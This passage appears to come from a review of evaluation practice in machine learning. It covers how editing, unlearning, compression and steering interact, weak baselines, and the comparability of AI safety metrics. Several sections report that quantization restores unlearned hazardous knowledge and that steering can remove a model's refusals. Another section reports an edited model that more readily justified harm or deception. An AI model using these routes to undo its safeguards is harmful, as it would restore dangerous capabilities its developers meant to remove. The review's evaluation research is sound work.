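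| SparseGPT | 0.96 / 0.99 | 0.86 / 0.85 | 0.87 / 0.91 |
| AWQ | 0.95 / 0.99 | 0.91 / 1.00 | 0.93 / 0.92 |
| GPTQ | 0.79 / 0.43 | 0.58 / 0.21 | 0.84 / 0.81 |

Compressing before editing was better with Wanda and worse with GPTQ, so no single rule about order would have worked. The developer would not have noticed the problem from a test of general ability either. With LoRA and GPTQ, MMLU accuracy differed by about one percentage point between the two orders, while edit success differed by 37 points.

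Editing and unlearning combined well when the unlearning method was RMU. Edit success stayed at 0.96 or above with all three editors, in either order. When the unlearning method was gradient difference, edits made by fine-tuning scored 0.99 in one order and 0.32 in the other. RMU and MEMIT had changed different layers of the model, but they still combined well when the team made them change the same layers. This may have been an easy test, because the edited facts were unrelated to the unlearned topics, weapons and hacking. A developer who must correct one fact about a person and delete another would be changing closely related knowledge.

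### Six orders for three changes

Kolbeinsson and colleagues also applied MEMIT, RMU and Wanda in all six orders to each of two versions of Llama-3 8B, the base version and the one trained to follow instructions. Lower accuracy on WMDP is better.

| Order | Base: edit success (%) | Base: WMDP (%) | Instruct: edit success (%) | Instruct: WMDP (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compress, unlearn, edit | 99.2 | 30.8 | 86.7 | 31.5 |
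| Compress, edit, unlearn | 95.9 | 31.3 | 99.1 | 34.7 |
| Edit, compress, unlearn | 99.5 | 27.6 | 94.6 | 27.0 |
| Edit, unlearn, compress | 99.5 | 28.0 | 91.5 | 27.4 |
| Unlearn, compress, edit | 93.0 | 28.2 | 86.0 | 26.4 |
| Unlearn, edit, compress | 94.7 | 28.2 | 74.8 | 26.3 |

On the instruction-tuned model, the order that preserved the most edits also left the most hazardous knowledge, and the one that preserved the fewest left the least. An editing team and an unlearning team that each looked only at its own score would have recommended opposite orders.

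The paper's advice is inconsistent. Kolbeinsson and colleagues recommend unlearning before compression, based on the results for pairs of methods. They also recommend compressing first, then unlearning, then editing, based on the results for all three. But editing first, then compressing, then unlearning beat that order on both measures in both models, although it lowered MMLU scores by about two to three points.

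These results also cast doubt on the lowest MEMIT score in the first table. MEMIT followed by Wanda scored only 0.70 on the base model, yet adding RMU afterwards apparently raised edit success to 99.5%. Pruning 35% of the weights also gave a higher score, 0.85, than pruning 25%. On two other models, Mistral 7B and Yi 1.5 9B, the order of MEMIT and Wanda made almost no difference. The evidence that order can matter is stronger than the evidence for this particular gap.

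### Later tests of compression and further training

Later work has mostly examined one pair of changes at a time. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024) reported a much worse interaction than Kolbeinsson and colleagues had found. After a form of gradient ascent on MUSE's Harry Potter task, a model retained 13% of the knowledge it was supposed to forget. Quantizing the model raised this to about 89% without further training.

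*QUAIL* (2026) explains how rounding can undo unlearning. With $N$ bits, quantization replaces a weight $w$ with the nearest of a set of evenly spaced values:

$$Q(w) = \Delta \cdot \mathrm{round}\!\left(\frac{w - w_{\min}}{\Delta}\right) + w_{\min}, \qquad \Delta = \frac{w_{\max} - w_{\min}}{2^N}$$

Suppose the weights range from $-0.8$ to $0.8$. With four bits, the step $\Delta$ is 0.1. If unlearning moves a weight from 0.31 to 0.33, both values round to 0.3 and the change disappears. With eight bits, the step is 0.00625 and the change survives. Unlearning methods are designed to change a model as little as possible to protect its other abilities, so rounding is more likely to erase their changes.

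The failure depends on the method. In Kolbeinsson and colleagues' tests, a model with RMU and four-bit AWQ scored about 27% or 28% on WMDP in either order. Several newer unlearning papers now include a quantization test:

- *KUDA* (2026) found no consistent return of knowledge, but some loss of utility at four bits.
- *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) had mixed results at four bits. The score for answering questions about forgotten news rose from 19.4 to 28.8, while the score for the Harry Potter books fell from 30.9 to 25.5.
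- *Hallucination-Guided Unlearning* (2026) reported WMDP accuracy of 25.4% when eight-bit compression came after unlearning and 25.1% when it came before.

The last result slightly favours compressing first, contrary to the 2024 advice for pairs, but the difference is too small to matter much. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) found that models unlearned with two older methods, gradient ascent and NPO, lost much of their utility after four-bit compression when the methods had no added term to protect other knowledge.

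Further training can undo edits too. *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Your Edits?* (2025) made 1,000 edits to Llama2 with AlphaEdit, then fine-tuned the model on common-sense questions using LoRA. Edit success fell from 93.2% to 50.5%. Later training can overwrite the space that AlphaEdit uses for new facts. MEMIT's edits lasted better, and in one case edit success rose by 3.4 points after fine-tuning on unrelated data.

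Even a single method can cause problems when it is used repeatedly. When Luo and colleagues made a model unlearn five facts one after another, accuracy on the first fact fell from 54.2% to 27.2%. They concluded that unlearning is more disruptive than editing, although editing had affected related knowledge more often when they tested single changes.

*Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) found that safety gains in AI agents lasted through later training for helpfulness, whereas earlier research had consistently found safety training easy to undo. This may be because safe and helpful behaviour overlap more when a model acts as an agent.

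### When steering one behaviour changes another

A single change can also affect several behaviours at once. SteerScope had shown that stronger steering tends to bring greater side effects. *SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2026) looked more closely at effects on safety, using 18 datasets to measure nine aspects of a model's behaviour: refusal, explicit and implicit bias, two kinds of hallucination, social behaviour (including flattering users and encouraging them to keep chatting), reasoning, honesty, and moral and political judgement.

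One study tested five steering methods on Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. DIM finds a direction by taking a difference of mean activations, then removes the activations' component along that direction. ACE does the same but then restores the component to its average level in contrasting examples. CAA adds a difference of mean activations taken from multiple-choice prompts. PCA adds the direction along which activations vary most, and LAT adds the direction along which differences between pairs of activations vary most.

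Siu and colleagues measure side effects, which they call entanglement, as

$$\text{Entanglement} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{d=1}^{n}\left(y_d^{\text{steered}} - y_d\right)^2}$$

where $y_d$ is the original score on dataset $d$ and the $n$ datasets exclude the behaviour being steered. If four scores change by $+3$, $-4$, 0 and 0 points, entanglement is 2.5 points. Because squaring removes the sign, the team also calculated harmful and beneficial changes separately. In the table, each pair gives harm first and benefit second, in percentage points. It leaves out political views, where neither direction counts as better.

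| Side effect on | Removing refusal | Reducing hallucination | Reducing bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social behaviour | 12.9 / 1.5 | 3.4 / 2.6 | 3.0 / 2.1 |
| Moral judgement | 9.3 / 2.7 | 6.5 / 2.2 | 3.3 / 0.9 |
| Honesty | 3.6 / 5.5 | 2.4 / 1.9 | 2.7 / 1.5 |
| Hallucination | 2.7 / 1.7 | – | 1.6 / 1.5 |
| Bias | 2.6 / 1.0 | 2.6 / 1.2 | – |
| Refusal | – | 0.6 / 0.4 | 0.7 / 0.3 |
| Reasoning | 0.9 / 0.2 | 1.1 / 0.3 | 0.8 / 0.3 |

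The largest side effects came from removing refusal, an attack on a model's safeguards. Siu and colleagues did not test increasing refusal because earlier work had shown that it makes models refuse everything. The first column is therefore weak evidence about the side effects of making a model safer, but the other two columns also contain mostly harmful changes.

Some of these side effects were hard to predict. Steering against hallucination moved Gemma's political answers to the left and Llama's to the right. Two methods for steering Llama towards better moral judgement made it more biased. Methods with the same target could also have different side effects. On Llama, both PCA and CAA reduced unsupported factual claims, but PCA also reduced errors about a text in the prompt, while CAA increased them.

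Reasoning scores changed by only about one point in every column. A steering evaluation that tested only reasoning, much as editing and unlearning papers often rely on MMLU, would have shown almost no damage. By default, the team rejected any steering setting that changed the model's predictions on ordinary instructions too much. Removing this filter often more than doubled entanglement, but the side effects in the table occurred even with it in place.

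Applying steering only to relevant prompts usually gave a better balance between effect and side effects. It worked poorly for bias because the bias prompts were too similar to ordinary ones. On Llama, steering against hallucination this way still left the model more biased and partly willing to answer harmful requests.

The evidence on social behaviour is less precise than it appears in the table. GPT-4o judged the replies, and its agreement with human raters was only moderately high, so Siu and colleagues describe the results as trends. They also limited replies to 64 tokens.

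Unlearning can also change a model's behaviour outside the topic it targets. *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment* (2025) used unlearning to make Mistral and Qwen models stop refusing requests on one topic. When that topic was safety, the models' behaviour on cybersecurity and bias changed too, much as it did after fine-tuning.

Shared tests can reveal such effects. *SafeTune* (2026), a software library, uses the same evaluation protocol for repairing weights, safety retraining, unlearning and steering. But a fixed set of tests can miss a change that nobody expected.

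### Looking for changes that nobody listed

*Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) compares an original model with a modified one using the text they write. The method groups similar prompts and collects both models' answers. A language model then reads about 20 pairs of answers from one group and proposes a difference between the two models.

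A second language model then tests the proposal on answers to new prompts. It receives one answer at a time, without a label showing which model wrote it, and scores how well the answer fits each side of the proposed difference. If the difference is real, these scores should separate the two models' answers. The team keeps only proposals that pass a statistical test corrected for the number of proposals tested.

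To check the procedure, Pope and colleagues instructed a model to adopt one of 36 personas. In every run, the procedure identified the persona from at least one group of prompts written to test for something else. They then applied it to three real changes:

- reasoning distillation, in which a Llama-3.1-8B model learned from the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model;
- ten edits to Llama3-8B with ROME;
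- a version of Llama2-7B that had unlearned Harry Potter.

The table shows the average number of proposed differences that passed.

| Prompts | Number proposed | Distillation | Editing | Unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personality and values | 135 | 108 | 41 | 0 |
| Openings about people and groups | 50 | 25 | 37 | 10 |
| Questions about common misconceptions | 15 | 13 | 13 | 0.7 |

The distilled model reasoned step by step, as intended. It also stayed on topic better, described itself as an AI without personal goals and more often supported human supervision. Pope and colleagues suggest that it learned these other behaviours from DeepSeek's model along with the reasoning.

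The effects of editing were more surprising because ROME had changed only ten facts. The edited model often drifted into the politics of Albania, Belarus or the Soviet Union, and one of the edits had involved Tirana, the capital of Albania. The model also described entertainers as political figures, turned conversations into questionnaires, and was more likely to justify harm or deception. On the prompts about people and groups, more differences passed for editing than for distillation, even though distillation is a much broader change.

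A conventional test compared the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" on the personality prompts and showed almost no change. The usual editing metrics cover the new fact, its paraphrases and a sample of unrelated answers. They would not normally include a check for mentions of Albania when the model writes about an entertainer.

The unlearned model showed no detectable change on the personality prompts. On the prompts about people and groups, it more often left blanks, gave vague answers or got facts wrong. The effect was mild, but a test of Harry Potter knowledge alone would have missed it.

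These results do not rank the three fields, because each involved one method and a different original model. Passing shows only that a proposal is useful for telling two models apart, and some of its details may still be wrong. The procedure can miss rare failures, and its findings depend on the prompts. But generating and checking a proposal costs about nine cents, or around $18 for all 200, so a developer could afford to repeat the search after every edit, deletion or compression.

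## Weak and missing baselines across machine learning

Research on baselines in other parts of machine learning helps show whether unlearning, editing and steering are unusual. It covers two faults. Researchers can run their field's older methods badly, as editing researchers did with fine-tuning, which makes new methods look better than they are. They can also leave out a rival method because it comes from another field. Several surveys have counted weak baselines and found that they are common. The evidence on omitted rivals comes from individual cases, partly because there are no results to count when nobody ran the method.

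### How tuning can create a winner

Most methods have settings that the researcher must choose, such as the size of each training step. Take two invented methods, A and B, that are equally good. For either one, a setting picked at random gives an accuracy anywhere between 60% and 80%, with all values equally likely. If a researcher tries $n$ settings and keeps the best, the expected accuracy is

$$60 + 20 \cdot \frac{n}{n+1}$$

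Suppose methods A and B are equally good, but A's inventor tries 50 settings for A and only one for B. On average A scores 79.6% and B scores 70%, and A wins 50 out of 51 such comparisons. Trying five settings for B would cut the average gap to 2.9 points, but A would still win about 91% of the time. The two methods have an even chance of winning only if both get the same number of tries. Default settings are usually better than a random pick, so real gaps are probably smaller than in this example.

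The mistake can spread if another researcher copies B's 70% into a new paper and reports that method C reaches 75%. C looks like an advance, although a well-tuned B would beat it by almost five points. *Are We Really Making Much Progress?* (Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach, 2019) describes how this happens when researchers take baselines only from the same family as their own method. If the first deep learning methods for a task beat only weak baselines, later ones can beat those methods and still lose to a simple method from outside deep learning.

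*Sources of Irreproducibility in Machine Learning* (Gundersen, Kirkpatrick and colleagues, 2023) lists 41 design choices that can lead to false conclusions, including the choice of baselines, unequal computing budgets and selective tuning. The usual remedy is to give every method the same tuning budget, as *Best Practices for Empirical Meta-Algorithmic Research* (Eimer, Schäpermeier and colleagues, 2025) recommends, but this multiplies the computation an experiment needs by the number of baselines.

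### Earlier reviews

In *NIPS - Not Even Wrong?*, Király, Mateen and Sonabend (2018) screened 679 abstracts from the 2017 edition of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and assessed 121 papers that proposed new prediction methods. Only 55% of these papers compared the method with the state of the art, and 3% made a formal statistical comparison. No result for an uninformed baseline, meaning a guess that ignores the input, appeared in 91% of them. This omission may matter less than the figure suggests, since most readers know that guessing among ten equally common classes gives 10% accuracy. Király and colleagues checked only whether a comparison was present, so a paper with a badly tuned baseline would have passed.

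*A Metric Learning Reality Check* (Musgrave, Belongie and Lim, 2020) reran methods from metric learning, which trains a network to place similar images close together, for example so that a shop can find products resembling a customer's photo. Papers on these methods often claimed to have more than doubled the performance of the contrastive loss, a training method from 2006. Musgrave and colleagues gave each method the same network and 50 rounds of automatic tuning, then averaged ten training runs. The table shows the percentage of images whose nearest neighbour belonged to the same class.

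| Method | Year | Birds | Cars | Products |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive loss | 2006 | 68.1 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Triplet loss | 2006 | 64.2 | 79.1 | 72.7 |
| Multi-similarity loss | 2019 | 65.0 | 85.1 | 74.5 |
| SoftTriple loss | 2019 | 67.3 | 84.5 | 76.1 |
| CosFace, from face verification | 2018 | 67.3 | 85.5 | 75.8 |
| ArcFace, from face verification | 2019 | 67.5 | 85.4 | 76.2 |

The oldest method scored highest on the bird dataset and was less than four points behind the best method on the other two. So there had been some progress, but far less than the papers claimed.

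Musgrave and colleagues traced some of the low baseline scores to a 2016 paper whose code used only a small part of the information in each batch of images. The code also set one parameter of the triplet loss to 1, when the best value is usually around 0.1. Most later papers cited the low scores instead of running the old methods again. Comparisons were also unfair because one widely cited paper used a stronger network than its competitors did, and most papers chose their settings by looking at the test results.

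The last two rows show the problem of missing baselines. CosFace and ArcFace came from face recognition research, and metric learning papers had consistently left them out, although nothing in either method depends on faces. Without any training on faces, they scored as well as or slightly better than metric learning's own best methods on cars and products. Metric learning papers had therefore omitted some of their strongest competitors, though the margins are too small to show that face researchers had found something better.

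Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues found a similar pattern in recommender systems, which suggest films or products to users. In their first study, they used the original code to try to reproduce 18 deep learning papers from major conferences between 2015 and 2018, and succeeded with seven. Simple methods, such as recommending what similar users liked, often beat six of the seven. On one dataset, recommending the same popular items to everyone put the right item in the top five 54% of the time, compared with 42% for the deep learning method.

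The longer study, *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research* (Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues, 2019; journal version 2021), covered 26 papers and reproduced 12. Nearest-neighbour and other simple methods beat the deep learning method in eight cases. When the team added older linear models, only one of the 12 deep learning methods clearly beat the alternatives, and only on one dataset. The team tried 50 settings for each baseline but kept the published settings for almost all the deep learning methods, which is defensible because the original researchers had already chosen those settings for the same data. The 14 papers that the team could not reproduce may have contained better or worse methods, so the share of methods that showed no clear advantage, 11 out of 12, is not an estimate for the whole field.

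Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues found that two of their strongest baselines were simple methods based on random walks between users and items. They note that hardly anyone used or cited either method, although leading venues had published both. Researchers can therefore overlook a strong method even within their own field.

### What the counts from 2026 measure

Studies that rerun methods cover a few dozen papers at most, because rerunning takes so much work. Language models can now extract results from far more papers. *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning* (Ritzert, November 2026) analyses 27,723 results from 885 peer-reviewed papers. Graph machine learning makes predictions from networks of connected things, such as papers that cite each other or atoms in a molecule. In 67.1% of the papers, at least one method scored significantly worse than it had in an earlier paper on the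 same dataset.

Ritzert also measured how much the difference mattered. If $p$ is the score in the paper, $c$ the best score on record for the same method and $s$ the best score for any method, the measure is

$$\frac{|p - c|}{|p - s|}$$

Suppose a paper reports 70 points for a baseline and 80 for the best method, but another paper had obtained 76 with the same baseline. The higher baseline score closes 60% of the gap. In 38.5% of cases, the higher score closed at least half of the gap, so many baselines were much closer to the best methods than readers would have thought.

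A paper counts towards the 67.1% if even one of its results is too low, so the figure doesn't mean that two-thirds of the papers reached a wrong conclusion. The average paper contributed about 31 results. If each had an independent 3.5% chance of being too low, about 67% of papers would contain at least one such result. The problem is still real, because the true rate varies by dataset, and on one dataset 29.6% of individual results were too low.

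Some of the low scores may also be artefacts. Ritzert compared many pairs of numbers without correcting for the number of tests, and treated any difference as significant when neither paper reported a margin of error. When more papers report a method, it is also more likely that one of them had a lucky run or used an easier test. Ritzert used rules to exclude incompatible results but accepts that some may remain.

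In another respect, the count is too low, because it includes a weak baseline only if someone else has published a better score. A similar count in metric learning before 2020 would have missed many of the poor scores for the contrastive loss, because so many papers had copied the same numbers. The graph learning count also leaves out any strong method from a neighbouring field that no graph learning paper has tested.

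Ritzert reports that graph researchers often underestimate one simple baseline, a plain neural network that ignores the graph's connections. On Cornell, a small dataset of web pages, the best recorded score for this network beat every graph method in 57.3% of the papers that used the dataset. The count includes scores published after some of those papers, so their authors could not always have known about them. Cornell is still a poor test of methods designed to use connections, because the connections add so little there.

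Researchers who build geospatial foundation models have a more basic difficulty, because they often test their models on different benchmarks. These models learn from satellite images and other data about the Earth, and others adapt them to tasks such as mapping crops or floods. Corley, Lehmann and colleagues (2026), in *No One Knows the State of the Art in Geospatial Foundation Models*, examined 152 papers from 2019 to 2025, including some of their own. The papers used 401 benchmarks in 1,046 evaluations, an average of 2.6 evaluations per benchmark. Of the 143 papers for which the team could calculate the overlap, 35% used none of the ten most popular benchmarks.

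The published results overlap too little for anyone to derive an overall ranking from them. Variety in benchmarks is not itself a fault, since someone who needs flood maps has little use for a crop benchmark. The survey shows that a buyer often can't tell which model is better, not that the models work badly.

Papers that tested the same model on the same benchmark sometimes reported different scores. Corley and colleagues found 252 combinations of model, benchmark and type of evaluation that appeared in at least two papers. The scores differed by at least five points in 47 of them, and by at least ten in 18. On a test of mapping cashew plantations, the model CROMA scored 30.1 in one paper and 62.2 in another. The papers gave too little detail to establish whether they had used CROMA in the same way, so an unreported difference in procedure may explain the gap.

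The median difference was only 0.1 points. That is reassuring if the teams ran the models separately, but much less so if one team copied the other's number. Corley and colleagues therefore want every paper to mark each baseline as copied or rerun. This would take almost no effort, and it would have exposed the repeated numbers in metric learning. They also propose shared software that runs every model the same way, much as OpenUnlearning does for unlearning.

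Even with sound baselines, a better average score may not mean that a model is reliably better. Oh (2026), in *State-of-the-Art Claims Require State-of-the-Art Evidence*, took up to 20 of the top models on each of ten public leaderboards and compared them in pairs. Oh checked whether the model with the better average also won on more than 60% of the tasks, led by a small but meaningful margin, and stayed ahead after the removal of any fifth of the datasets. In more than half of the comparisons, that model failed at least one of these tests. A high failure rate is less surprising when there are three tests, and a fragile lead can still be real. But a ranking based on averages alone doesn't show how often the lower-ranked model wins.

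### Four fields that detect a classifier's mistakes

None of these surveys measures how often researchers ignore methods from neighbouring fields. The closest parallel to unlearning, editing and steering comes from image classification, where researchers in four fields wanted to know when a classifier would make a mistake. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) tested the four fields' methods against each other.

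The fields defined the task differently. Misclassification detection means separating a classifier's right answers from its wrong ones, usually on images like those in training. Out-of-distribution detection means finding images unlike the training data. In selective classification, the classifier can decline to answer, and researchers measure the errors that remain. Research on predictive uncertainty aims to make the classifier's probabilities meaningful. Papers in all four fields had much the same stated aim, to make classifiers safe to use by catching their errors.

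The scoring rules could reward different responses to the same image. Suppose a classifier trained on common dog breeds correctly labels a rare breed as a dog. An out-of-distribution test may reward a method for flagging the image, although the classifier was right. The same test also rewards a method for accepting a familiar image that the classifier gets wrong.

Jaeger and colleagues used a measure from selective classification, the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC). It is the average error rate among accepted predictions as more are accepted, in order of decreasing confidence. For example, if one of four predictions is wrong and has the lowest confidence, the error rates after accepting one, two, three and four predictions are 0, 0, 0 and 1/4, and their average is about 0.06. If the wrong prediction has the highest confidence, the error rates are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4, and the average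 is about 0.52. A lower score is better, and a method can improve it by ranking errors lower or by making the classifier more accurate.

The simplest method in the test was the softmax score, the probability that the classifier gives to its chosen answer. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) proposed it for detecting both mistakes and unfamiliar inputs, before most of the more elaborate methods existed. The table gives part of the results for one type of network, with AURC multiplied by 1,000. "New subgroups" are unfamiliar examples of known classes, and "new classes" are examples of classes the classifier had never learned.

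| Method | Field | Wildlife photos, as in training | Wildlife photos, new subgroups | Small images, as in training | Small images, new classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax score | simple baseline | 62.3 | 69.5 | 70.2 | 321 |
| Softmax score averaged over 50 runs | predictive uncertainty | 52.6 | 65.9 | 67.0 | 318 |
| ConfidNet | misclassification detection | 143 | 144 | 72.7 | 285 |
| DeepGamblers | selective classification | 101 | 88.8 | 89.8 | 291 |
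| DeVries and Taylor's method | out-of-distribution detection | 95.8 | 100 | 91.3 | 338 |
| Maximum logit | out-of-distribution detection | 90.2 | 87.8 | 87.6 | 270 |

The averaged version of the softmax score comes from running the classifier 50 times with random parts switched off. Either it or the plain softmax score was best or close to best on every dataset when the images resembled the training data or showed known classes under changed conditions. When the images showed new classes, methods from out-of-distribution detection often did better, including the maximum logit, which is the largest of the network's raw outputs before it converts them into probabilities. Their advantage was clearest when the new images were unrelated to the task, such as house numbers shown to a classifier of animals and vehicles.

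DeVries and Taylor's method, ConfidNet and DeepGamblers had never appeared in the same comparison, although Jaeger and colleagues considered them technically very similar. This was partly because a common score in misclassification detection cannot fairly compare methods that change the classifier. It measures only how well a method ranks the classifier's errors, and each changed classifier makes different errors. ConfidNet had scored higher than the averaged softmax on two standard datasets by this measure. But training for the averaged version also made the classifier more accurate, and when Jaeger and colleagues counted both ranking and accuracy, ConfidNet did worse.

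They also found that many papers had probably weakened the softmax baseline by accident. A very confident classifier produces probabilities such as 0.999999999, which round to 1 in standard 32-bit numbers. Predictions that differ in confidence then get the same score, so the method can no longer rank them. With one modern network on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, switching to 64-bit numbers lowered the softmax score's AURC from 3.48 to 0.95, again multiplied by 1,000. The weak baseline had gone unnoticed within these fields because they did not compare their methods with each other.

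Later work has partly joined the fields. *Typicalness-Aware Learning for Failure Detection* (2024) adopts the broader task, in which a method should accept correct answers even on unusual images and reject both mistakes and new classes. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) reuses Jaeger and colleagues' benchmark but criticises the usual ways of scoring it. According to *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026), failure detection papers now often include out-of-distribution methods as baselines, and those methods generally do worse at the task.

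The softmax score is still used as a baseline, although it is not always the best method. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) reviews careful evaluations in which elaborate methods rarely beat simple ones, and a medical imaging benchmark in which no method was best overall. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) describes rankings that change with the dataset, the network and its training.

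The most useful result may be a method that combines ideas from two of the fields. In *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, Shin and Kim (2026) asked why out-of-distribution methods did worse at finding mistakes, although they use far more information about each image. These methods measure how far the network's internal representation of an image lies from those of the training images. Shin and Kim found that most of this distance repeated what the softmax score already captured. The exception was how unusual the image was for its predicted class in directions that don't help tell classes apart.

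They added this part to the softmax score and tested the combination on 385 pairings of a network with a type of changed image. In 382 of them, the combination did at least as well as the softmax score alone. On two versions of the same network, the gains were only 0.42 and 0.08 percentage points, with the smaller gain where the softmax score already worked well. Someone who only ranked the two fields' methods would have discarded the out-of-distribution approach, including the part that improved the softmax score.

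One reasonable objection to a single ranking is that an engineer may want to detect a broken camera even when the classifier happens to give the right answer, and that some anomaly detectors work with data that has no classes. Jaeger and colleagues accept that such uses need their own tests, but they object when researchers promise to catch a classifier's mistakes and then measure something else. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) argues that the standard methods don't even measure whether an input comes from outside the training distribution. If so, a separate benchmark would not be enough to make the field's scores meaningful.

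### Baselines written by a language model

One reason for weak baselines is that a good one takes time to build, and its builder has little to gain if it beats the new method. In *Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines*, Ellington, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a language model, Claude Opus 5, to build them. They collected 36 prediction tasks from studies in *Nature*, *Science*, *Cell* and related journals that had each proposed a deep learning method. The model received the training data and wrote a program to make the predictions. The program could run for up to 30 minutes on an ordinary processor and could not use pretrained networks.

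The team measured the result as

$$\text{strength} = \frac{M_{\text{auto}} - M_{\text{trivial}}}{M_{\text{deep}} - M_{\text{trivial}}}$$

where $M_{\text{auto}}$ is the automatic baseline's score, $M_{\text{deep}}$ is the published score of the deep learning method, and $M_{\text{trivial}}$ is the score of a trivial rule, such as always predicting the average. If the trivial rule scores 0.50, the published method 0.90 and the automatic baseline 0.88, the strength is 0.38 / 0.40, or 95%.

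The median strength across the 36 tasks was 95.5%, and the mean was 85.7%. The typical automatic baseline matched or beat the published method in 12 tasks. The language model made five attempts at each task, and 157 of the 180 attempts produced usable predictions. Counting the failures as zero lowered the mean to 79.6% but left the median unchanged.

The third of studies identified here may still have value. Their methods may offer an explanation or a scientific insight that a better prediction cannot replace, and some applications depend on the last 5% of accuracy. The 36 studies had also all made their data public, so they may differ from the rest of the literature.

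The comparison may favour the automatic baselines. Ellington and colleagues used the published scores of the deep learning methods rather than rerunning them, and could not always reconstruct the original task exactly. The language model may have been trained on some of the papers or data. In most tasks it also had access to the score it had to beat, though not to the test answers. Calling the baselines "simple" is also generous, since 47 of the 157 programs used a neural network library. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that automatic baselines could come close to deep learning than that deep learning was unnecessary.

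This is still a useful check for an author or reviewer. If a program comes close after half an hour, that is a good reason to ask for a stronger comparison, though it doesn't settle the matter. Failure to find a good baseline is weaker evidence, because a human expert might have done better on the six of the 36 tasks where the automatic baselines reached less than half strength. On a smaller set of nine tasks, four of them also among the 36, a single attempt reached an average strength of 0.88. Letting the model revise its work for five hours raised this to 0.96, but with so few tasks the difference was not statistically significant.

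The approach should work best where researchers already agree on the data and the score, as they do for most prediction tasks. It would have helped with recommender systems, where the competing methods were known and mainly needed tuning. A language model could also run methods from a neighbouring field if someone told it to include them, but it would still need a definition of success. For example, a language model might write a simple baseline like the one in RWKU, which instructs the model being tested to behave as if it had forgotten a person. Before anyone could automate that comparison, they would have to decide whether an instruction that leaves every fact in the weights should count as unlearning.

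## Whether AI safety results can be compared and reproduced

Another team trying to use a published AI safety result can run into three problems. The team may be unable to rerun the experiment. It may get the same number but find that the result doesn't hold for another model or other prompts. Or the result may hold, but its measure can't be compared with the one in a rival paper. Many safety papers report an "attack success rate" or a "safety score", but these shared names don't guarantee that the papers define success in the same way.

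Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, write the step from a score to a conclusion as

$$M(F) \wedge A \rightarrow I$$

where $M(F)$ is the measured performance of a set of models $F$, $A$ is a set of further assumptions and $I$ is the conclusion. To conclude that a model would do as well on new prompts, a researcher has to assume that the test prompts are a large enough random sample and that the model's developers did not train on them. To conclude that the model is safer, the researcher also has to assume that the score captures safety.

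### One name for several measurements

*AISafetyBenchExplorer* (Solanke, 2026) catalogues 195 safety benchmarks released between 2018 and 2026. A second part of the catalogue lists each metric with its definition, formula and any departure from the usual meaning of its name. Solanke used a standard extraction prompt and fixed lists of terms to keep the records consistent, but does not explain the search method or give the total number of metrics.

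Metrics with the same name often differed in what was judged, who judged it and how the results were combined. One "safety score" requires a model never to reveal forbidden information, another gives equal weight to several aspects of a student's safety, and a third is a weighted score for medical safety. Some refusal metrics measure whether a model refuses harmful requests, while others measure whether it avoids refusing safe ones. The catalogue shows that these differences occur across many kinds of metric but not how often, and Solanke acknowledges that a full count would strengthen the case.

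"Attack success rate" is among the names that Solanke considers most misleading. Suppose a researcher sends a model five harmful requests, twice each, and gets these ten answers:

| Request | First answer | Second answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Refusal | Full instructions |
| 2 | Vague remarks | Refusal |
| 3 | Off-topic text | Refusal |
| 4 | Refusal | Partial instructions |
| 5 | Refusal | Refusal |

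One team has people read the ten answers and counts those that give harmful help. Two do, so the attack success rate is 20%. Another team searches for refusal phrases and counts a request as a successful attack if either of its answers lacks one. That is true of four of the five requests, so the attack success rate is 80%. Changing only the judge, or only the unit from answers to requests, would double the first team's rate to 40%. The phrase search gives a higher rate because it also counts the vague and off-topic answers.

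The same metric can mean different things for different topics. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% relied mainly or entirely on pass or fail rates. Only 36 distinguished between levels of harm, and 14 of those gave a principled reason for the levels. The team coded the benchmarks by hand and treats the exact counts as indicative.

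Yu and colleagues suggest multiplying the share of requests that a model does not refuse by how common such requests are in real conversations. In their example, Claude 3 Haiku refused 95.1% of requests for hateful or toxic content, a category that made up 0.14% of real conversations, and 84.8% of requests for sexual content, which made up 5.93%. By the formula, about 70 queries per million would be hateful requests that the model does not refuse, compared with about 9,000 for sexual content. The second estimate is about 130 times the first, although the refusal rates differ by only about ten points. The paper prints a lower figure for sexual content, which does not follow from its formula.

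### Small samples and unreliable judges

Two teams that agree on a definition can still get different answers by chance. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, note that common safety datasets contain only 100 to 500 harmful prompts. If an attack has a true success rate $p$ and a researcher tests it on $n$ prompts, the standard error of the measured rate is

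$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With 75 successes on 150 prompts, the measured rate is 50%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 41.7% to 58.3%. Some papers use as few as 40 prompts, which would widen the margin to about 15 points on either side.

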